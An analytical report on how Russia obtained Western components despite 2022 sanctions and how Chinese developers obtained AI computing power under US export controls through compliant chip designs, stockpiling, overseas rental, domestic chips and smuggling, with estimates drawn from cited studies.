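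Users have less need to get around a block when a close substitute is available, as the Americans who moved to XVideos and XNXX show. China may have taken advantage of this with Google. It slowed Google down for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to get used to Chinese alternatives. It blocked Instagram while protests were under way in Hong Kong, without waiting for a close Chinese equivalent to emerge.

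## Western chips and components reaching Russia since 2022

An arms industry needs physical parts in bulk every month, and someone has to ship and pay for each consignment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and several partners stopped selling it a wide range of technology. Their direct exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia almost disappeared, but Russia kept buying Western components through intermediaries, mostly in China and Hong Kong.

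### The bans and the priority list

The controls imposed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 mainly targeted its oil and gas industry. The 2022 bans were much broader, covering products that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value, according to *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). The United States also applies its controls to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

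The governments agreed on a Common High Priority List of the goods that matter most to Russian weapons makers. Atradius' *Are sanctions on strategic exports to Russia effective?* explains that its top tiers include electronic components found in Russian military systems, and that the governments added computer-controlled machine tools in February 2024. The list now has 50 types of goods. By the end of 2023, Ukrainian officials had recorded 2,797 foreign parts in Russian weapons. Companies based in the sanctioning countries accounted for 95 per cent of them, and American companies alone for 72 per cent.

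### How much Russia still imports

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so most researchers rely on mirror statistics, which use trading partners' records of their exports to Russia in place of Russia's own import records. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study, found that the countries with usable records account for 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's total imports.

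Mirror statistics, the export records of Russia's trading partners, miss some of this trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's priority goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's records stop in February 2024. Sellers who fear US sanctions have a reason to disguise their sales, and China and Hong Kong both seem to under-report their exports. Mirror statistics also show only the last leg of a shipment, so an American chip that a Hong Kong trader sells to Moscow appears as a Hong Kong export.

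Russian customs records of individual shipments leaked through unofficial channels until 2023. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses them to track the 45 types of goods then on the priority list and a broader set of inputs for military industry.

| Average monthly imports | Priority goods | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021–February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
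| March–July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August–December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January–October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russia's imports of priority goods nearly halved, then recovered within about six months of the invasion. In 2023 they were 10 per cent below the pre-war average. *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls*, from FREE Policy Briefs, reports a later estimate for the whole year that puts the gap at 2 per cent.

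Even the 10 per cent fall probably overstates the effect of the controls, because Russia stocked up in the last quarter of 2021, when it bought $1.59 billion of priority goods a month. Without those three months, the pre-war average was about $890 million a month, slightly less than Russia imported in 2023. Imports of the broader set of goods were still about a fifth below their pre-war level, excluding the same months, so Russian buyers apparently concentrated on the goods they needed most.

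Risinger and colleagues, using mirror statistics, find a much more favourable result, with total imports of priority goods falling by more than half for an extended period. They acknowledge that their method undercounts circumvention. The Russian records are more reliable for 2023 because they include sales that the exporting countries left out. Only mirror statistics are available for later years, so nobody knows how much of the reported decline is real.

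### Goods that never arrived in Kyrgyzstan

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), by economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), uses mirror statistics, comparing two countries' records of the same trade, to study European and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks.

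The study used difference-in-differences, the method Kreitmeir and Raschky used for Italy. It compared exports to Russia with exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods with other goods. Exports of every kind of product to Russia collapsed, but those of sanctioned industrial goods fell by roughly a further 89 per cent. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose 20 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

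Chupilkin and colleagues then looked for goods that Europe had recorded as exports but the three neighbours had not recorded as imports. Import figures are normally slightly higher than export figures because they include freight and insurance, and before 2022 the two sets of records matched closely. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points. More than $2 billion of exports a year had no matching import record, equal to about half of the abnormal increase in exports to the three countries. Lorries from Europe to Kyrgyzstan can drive through Russia, and much of the cargo presumably stayed in Russia.

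The gap between the two customs offices' records opened in the year of the sanctions and was larger for sanctioned goods. It was about a tenth as large for neutral neighbours outside the customs union, where border officials record goods leaving Russian territory. Together these patterns make an innocent explanation unlikely, although mismatched records can't prove where a machine ended up.

The route was nevertheless minor. The extra exports to the three neighbours, including the missing goods, equalled only about 10 per cent of Europe's lost direct trade with Russia in sanctioned goods, although the share was high for hundreds of specific products. Direct sales from China and Turkey replaced much more of this lost trade.

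### An American chip by way of Hong Kong

Bilousova and colleagues traced priority goods from producer to final shipment. The table shows the share of Russia's imports from January to October 2023 that involved companies or places in the sanctioning countries at each stage.

| Stage | Share in sanctioning countries |
|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Final seller | 9.7% |
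| Place of final shipment | 4.8% |

Mainland China shipped 53.2 per cent of the goods, Hong Kong 22.7 per cent, and Turkey and the United Arab Emirates about 5 per cent each. An American company's chip could go from a factory in Malaysia to a trader in Hong Kong and then to Moscow without any customs officer on the route being required to stop it. Most of this was ordinary bulk trade in countries that don't apply the controls, unlike the smuggling of AI chips into China in disguised servers. The best chance to stop such a chip is at the manufacturer's first sale to a distributor, because the manufacturer soon loses track of it after that.

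### What Russian buyers paid

In *From sanctions to price surges*, a study for the Bank of Finland, Korhonen and Simola (2025) found that the prices Russia paid for sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. In their example, reported by Fortune (2025), sales of Chinese ball bearings to Russia rose 76 per cent in value but fell 13 per cent in quantity between 2021 and 2024, so the average price doubled. Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose 25 to 55 per cent relative to the prices of Turkey's other exports.

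Because the import figures are in dollars, these mark-ups make the 2023 recovery look larger than it was in the number of components Russia received. If prices are 40 per cent higher, roughly the overall mark-up that Fortune reports for sanctioned products, a 10 per cent fall in value is a 36 per cent fall in quantity.

In a later *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that by 2025 Russia paid about 300 per cent more for Chinese priority goods than China's other customers did. Across all its suppliers, Russia's average mark-up over what importers worldwide paid was below 50 per cent for most of the war. The first figure shows how much Chinese sellers can charge a customer with few alternatives, while the second is closer to what the controls added to Russia's total bill.

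Estimates of the premium Russia pays for imports are uncertain because one customs code can cover cheap and expensive versions of a product. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that Russia's import prices jumped 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022, although its new suppliers were cheaper than its old ones. At least part of the increase therefore came from existing suppliers raising their prices.

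### Chinese substitutes

China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. This share includes both Western goods that Chinese traders resell and Chinese products that replace them. The two Kyiv studies of mirror statistics show large differences between types of goods.

| Priority goods | What changed after the invasion |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the largest source, but sold far less than the Netherlands alone had before |
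| Communications equipment and passive components | European and American sales of network equipment to Russia's customs-union partners rose |
| Other electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras | China's share grew, and Indian sales surged and collapsed in 2024 |
| Bearings and optical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced much of the European supply, probably with little overall decline |
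| Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia paid well above world prices |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | China replaced Western suppliers, and imports rose above the pre-war level at a mark-up of nearly 300 per cent |

Russia has largely switched to Chinese suppliers for static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. In 2021 it bought them about equally from China and the sanctioning countries, but by 2025 China supplied 95 per cent. For processors and controllers, Hong Kong, a re-export centre, took over the Western share, which suggests that the chips were still Western. Chinese parts made up only 4 per cent of the parts that Ukrainian officials had found in weapons by the end of 2023.

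Russian industry replaced little of the restricted technology with its own products. Simola (2024), in *Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products*, found that companies mostly switched to similar goods from other countries. Machine tools are the most worrying case for the sanctioning governments, because a factory that has bought a Chinese machine can use it to make weapons parts for years, even if later shipments stop.

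### Pressure on banks

In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury sanction foreign banks handling significant transactions for Russia's military industry (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base*). A bank earns a small fee on a shipment of components but could lose its access to dollars, which is a very large *L* in the cost model.

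The threat worked quickly in India. In 2023 India typically sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. By June 2024 monthly sales had reached $69 million. In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn its members. Sales still rose to $137 million in August, perhaps because traders were delivering existing orders, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat and partly to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade.

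The effect on China was weaker. At least two Chinese banks ordered reviews of their Russian business, and banks planned to drop clients on the sanctions list, according to Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order*, citing Bloomberg. Ribakova (2025) said in *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, that China's total exports to Russia shrank by about 1 per cent in the first half of 2024, after trade between the two countries grew 26 per cent in 2023. bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* describes more expensive imports and longer delivery times but only limited changes in trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the mark-up on Chinese priority goods, so the added burden may have been bank fees and delays, which customs prices don't capture.

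Other evidence suggests that banks are an effective control point. Chupilkin and colleagues found significantly less rerouting of products whose sellers usually rely on banks to finance the trade.

### Pressure on transit countries

At first the European Union let its exporters send goods through Russia to other countries. It banned this transit for dual-use goods in February 2023 and for industrial goods that June. The abnormal exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then began to decline, and the amount of missing dual-use goods fell relative to other missing goods. But the trade was still substantial at the end of 2023.

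Three years later Kyrgyzstan remained a problem. Asia-Plus' *The European Union imposes sanctions against Kyrgyzstan* (2026) reports that, by EU officials' calculations, the country's imports of sensitive European goods were up almost 800 per cent in the first ten months of 2025. In April 2026 the EU first used its anti-circumvention tool, which lets it ban exports of a product to an entire country. The ban covers metal-cutting machining centres and a category of communications equipment that includes network switches and routers, according to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026). That communications category accounts for almost all of the increase in communications exports to Russia's customs-union partners. The trade records that Risinger and Hilgenstock used end in 2025, too early to show whether the goods have moved to another route.

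Of these measures, the threat to banks seems to have caused the most delay and the sharpest fall in trade on any one route. Fines have been a minor cost. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US Commerce Department fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). By comparison, Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority goods in ten months of 2023.

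Ranking the measures by what happened after each one misses some of their effect, because traders also react to measures they expect. *Risk of Sanctions*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, estimates that trade in many goods fell months before governments sanctioned them, and that trade in some goods fell even though they were never sanctioned. Studies that use unsanctioned goods as their comparison therefore probably understate the total effect.

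### The parts found in 2026

Ukrainian officials had recorded 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapon systems by August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. They were still finding new ones that autumn. *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, had shown journalists guidance and navigation parts from the United States, Japan, Germany, Taiwan and elsewhere. It also reported that Russia could replace its intermediaries almost as fast as governments sanctioned them. In November, YAC News reported that a downed Geran-4 attack drone contained American chips dated March 2026. If the dates are right, the chips took less than nine months to get from factory to battlefield.

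In October Vlasiuk said that Dutch parts had almost disappeared from Russian weapons, while American and Swiss ones remained common. BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»* ("They are doing something wrong") reports him saying that investigators found components from the Swiss-based company STMicroelectronics in nine out of ten Russian drones. He also said Thailand had agreed to legislate export restrictions by the end of the year. China was a larger problem, because companies want to sell there and nobody really checks where their products go next.

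### Did the controls fail?

A shortage of chips did not stop Russia from making weapons, which supports the view that the controls failed. The Ukrainian government estimates that Russia's missile output rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023. Livingstone reports that by September 2026 Russia was making more than 100 ballistic and high-speed missiles a month, a narrower category than the Ukrainian estimates cover.

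But Russia's continued use of Western parts also shows that its designers had not found good replacements, which is why Bilousova and colleagues consider the controls potentially powerful. The better test of the controls is to compare what Russia produced with what it would have produced with free access to components.

Egorov and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the sanctions affected Russian imports and firms. They combined customs records with company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts, and compared Russian firms that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned with firms that had not. Total imports of sanctioned products fell 27 per cent through 2023, even after rerouting. The exposed firms' output fell 14 per cent, and competitors did not make up the loss. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines.

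The evidence therefore better supports the view that the controls raised costs and slowed Russian industry than the view that they achieved nothing, at least up to 2023. But they added little to the cost of the weapons that mattered most to Ukraine. Investigators have found 147 foreign parts in an Iskander-M ballistic missile. If each part normally cost $20, an invented figure, paying four times as much would add less than $9,000 to the cost of the missile. A government at war will readily pay that, and it can send scarce chips to its missile factories first. A civilian manufacturer that spends much of its budget on imported parts can't absorb higher prices as easily and doesn't get priority for scarce chips.

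## Lawful ways around the US limits on AI chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced processors that Chinese AI developers want. These were far easier to control than the ordinary components that Russia's arms makers mostly need and can buy from many traders, because there were only a few types and Nvidia designed nearly all of them. Within weeks Nvidia was selling a chip that the rule didn't cover. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad, learned to train models with less computing power, and turned to domestic chips. By late 2026 the Chinese government was keeping out most of the chips that the United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

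### Chips designed to miss the thresholds

The October 2022 rule required an export licence only if a chip reached two thresholds at once. The first was a computing performance score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Including the length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, and slow links leave each chip waiting for results from the others.

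Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, kept the computing performance the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor, to make the H800.

| Chip | Computing performance | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
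|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence until April 2025 |

In October 2023 the United States dropped the test of link speed. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) needed a licence, regardless of its link speed. For weaker chips the rule added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a designer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher.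 Sellers had to notify the government before selling chips in a lower tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the lower tier, with a TPP about 1 per cent under 2,400 and a density under 3.2. It had only 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance, which made it poor for training. But neither rule limited memory, and the H20's memory delivered 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters for running a finished model because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word. When the chip serves one user at a time, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Reading 40 gigabytes of weights takes an H20 about 10 milliseconds and an H100 about 12, so the H20 was competitive for some everyday use.

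The October 2023 rule also gave Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to smuggle. Before the rule, a smuggled H100 offered little more than faster links than the lawful H800. Afterwards, it had nearly seven times the computing performance of the best lawful chip. The large smuggling cases that US prosecutors have brought mostly concern shipments after that date. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect any later tightening to increase smuggling too, because limits on one route push demand towards the others. Nobody has measured how much of the demand for H800s shifted to smuggled chips.

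### Stockpiling

Companies that expect a restriction can buy ahead of it. High-Flyer, the investment fund that founded the AI developer DeepSeek, bought much of its cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of A800s, but $4 billion of that was for delivery in 2024, after the October rule. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, from Samsung. The United States restricted HBM sales to China four months later.

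Stockpiled chips become outdated quickly. Del Sozzo et al. found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the newest chips are more than four times as fast as three-year-old ones. Stockpiling therefore gave Chinese firms enough time to train the next model or two, but it did not let them keep up with companies that were free to buy each new generation.

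### Renting computing power abroad

A developer can rent time on someone else's chips over the internet instead of buying its own. The chip rules applied to shipments, so a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese company without sending them to China. Tang and Tran describe cloud rental as the easiest option for restricted companies, and refer to reports that some Chinese users hid their identity behind intermediaries.

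Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never let the company sell to China. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. Such signs show that developers had access to the chips, but not whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

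The United States moved to restrict overseas rental in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Sellers need a separate licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. This second requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements.

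Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, either in one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The law firm adds that the bureau made contestable claims about the legality of some earlier rentals, so this route may have been legally riskier than its users believed.

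Two problems could limit the rule's effect. First, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social media app displays, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a rented chip is running one. Second, a customer can split its work among unconnected data centres. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted earlier in 2026 said that if a developer can divide a job among ten clusters, officials might have to set the threshold ten times lower to catch it. That would also bring more university researchers and small companies under surveillance.

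The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. That estimate includes sales lost because of the new licences for the five countries, so it is an upper limit on what Chinese customers were renting. By comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre chips to China were only $2.4 billion in the quarter before the rule, so rental was probably the larger source of American computing power for Chinese developers, perhaps by a wide margin.

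### What DeepSeek's papers show

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company that made up for scarce chips with better engineering. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes a training run that took 2,048 H800 chips a little under two months, or 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million.

DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training around the H800's slow links. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and limited how many machines had to exchange data about each piece of text. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less computing and memory than 16-bit ones. V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. The report shows that DeepSeek produced a model close to the best American ones of its day on chips that Nvidia had altered to comply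 with the first rule, which is good evidence that slower links alone were a weak restriction.

The $5.576 million covers only part of the cost of developing V3, though many people took it to be the whole. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the price of the hardware, about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 a chip. Similarly, the $294,000 in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model, covers only extra training on top of V3. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a possible saving that a count of chip-hours would not show.

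The H800 was one of the most powerful chips in the world apart from its links to other chips, and DeepSeek could buy it only because the 2022 rule had a gap. DeepSeek's papers therefore don't show that a developer can do without restricted chips. More efficient methods also help companies that have plenty of chips, since an American developer can read the same papers and apply the methods to a larger cluster. In its paper on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek writes that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less computing. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

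### Domestic chips from Huawei and SMIC

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of them. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that other leading manufacturers use to print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government has not let their only maker, ASML, sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes some layers several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

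Software is now a bigger weakness for Huawei than the quality of a single chip, according to Tang and Tran. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two processors in one package, has roughly four-fifths of the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 processors, but CloudMatrix uses far more electricity. Tang and Tran also think the H200 keeps an advantage in large networks and in performance per watt.

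Estimates of China's AI chip output vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Tang and Tran cite researchers who expected all Chinese factories together to make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. These official claims, plans and forecasts count different things, so they support only a rough conclusion that Chinese output is growing and is still small next to Nvidia's.

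Memory may now limit production more than processors do. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November 2026. Huawei is selling chips with its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes it. The first version, announced in 2025, had a speed of 1,600 gigabytes a second, half that of the memory in Huawei's 910C and a third of that in Nvidia's H200. Huawei chose a cheaper design for that version and planned another with 4,000 gigabytes a second for the end of 2026, so the first figure is not the limit of what it can do.

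Chinese buyers are also paying more. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive worldwide. But domestic suppliers are taking over the market that Nvidia has lost. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to dominate the country's AI servers. Chips are in short supply, however, so a high share of sales doesn't mean that buyers are getting as many as they want.

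### Washington relaxes its limits and Beijing adds its own

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

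By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle to sales. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible hidden controls in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but the regulators then discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
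| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | |
| July to September 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Questions its security and discourages purchases |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Announces H200 sales, then opens case-by-case licensing | Approves imports selectively |
| May to August 2026 | Is reported to have approved ten Chinese buyers | Allows the first small deliveries |
| November 2026 | Restricts overseas rental | Still withholds approval for large imports |

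President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a rule of 13 January 2026 set the terms. Del Sozzo et al. calculated that the change would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay American orders and identify the final users, including anyone who would use the chips remotely. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to US customers. Each chip had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allowed the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff.

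Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice its expected domestic output of comparable chips. They also warn that American officials can do little to check who uses a chip once it is in China.

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government, seeking customers for Huawei, reportedly made some import approvals conditional on buying domestic chips as well, in a 70:30 ratio. According to a July report in The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of defence against a dominant state. The immediate effect on the companies is slower training and higher prices.

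### What had arrived by late 2026

Far fewer H200s reached mainland China than licences and announcements suggested. Li (2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

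AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by early November. If "several" means between three and ten, they received 30,000 to 100,000 in total, at most about a tenth of what the January rule allowed. Small numbers also came in through intermediaries. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

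That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, they would have averaged $4,000 each. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may have been stock that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or the anonymous estimate may be too high.

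Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason.

Chinese companies had meanwhile rushed to order the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that needed no licence and was made for professional desktop computers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia might deliver only 5 to 10 per cent, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so these orders probably overstate demand.

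### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics of the controls argue that they forced China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said US restrictions cut the company's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. He had a commercial interest in the argument, but Nvidia did lose customers, and internet companies that had preferred its chips ordered from Huawei and Cambricon instead. Those orders fund development and give programmers a reason to write software for Chinese chips. Tang and Tran add that intrusive licence conditions, such as a requirement to name every remote user, strengthen Beijing's wish for computing power that no foreign government can monitor.

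China's policy of self-reliance is much older than the controls. China set up a national fund to invest in chips in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to meet most of the country's need for key components at home. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule. American measures against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 may have added urgency to a policy already under way.

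In 2025 and 2026, Washington offered China the H20 and then the H200, and Beijing restricted both chips. This is some evidence that the controls weren't the main cause of China's drive for self-reliance, since Beijing would otherwise have been expected to ease off when the chips were offered. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that has been cut off once may stop trusting the supplier permanently, and Washington didn't promise that its concessions would last.

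The restrictions on finished chips probably helped Chinese producers by giving Huawei customers, while those on manufacturing equipment and memory probably made it harder to supply them. The Chinese industry has grown, but so far the shortage has continued. Reuters' source said that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised the sale of the chip in the meantime. A server with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay those prices if they could get enough domestic chips that did the same work.

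## Smuggling of AI chips into China

Chinese developers bought chips lawfully, rented them overseas and used domestic ones, but they were still short of Nvidia's best processors, and smugglers supplied some of the shortfall. Much of the trade was in complete servers that companies in other countries had bought under false pretences. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, so the people who bring them in face most of the risk of punishment. They charge for that risk, and the chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

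The most detailed estimate of the trade, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts for more than two. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's, or roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the time. The upper limit would be more than half of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

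### Estimating from both ends of the trade

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately at each of these points.

Epoch AI's median estimate of AI chips diverted to China is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate starts from 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists described chips as diverted or missing. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about 90 per cent of that. Epoch AI then lowers the figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and raises it for undiscovered smuggling.

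The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, close to the geometric midpoint of each range, the market would handle 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to 146,000. Its full calculation covers 2024 and 2025 and allows for more powerful chips in the second year. It gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

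Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain quantities, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrowed the range and put its lower limit at 290,000, higher than that of either estimate alone. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and partly cancel out. But the estimates share five cases and rely on much of the same journalism, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

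### The detection rate

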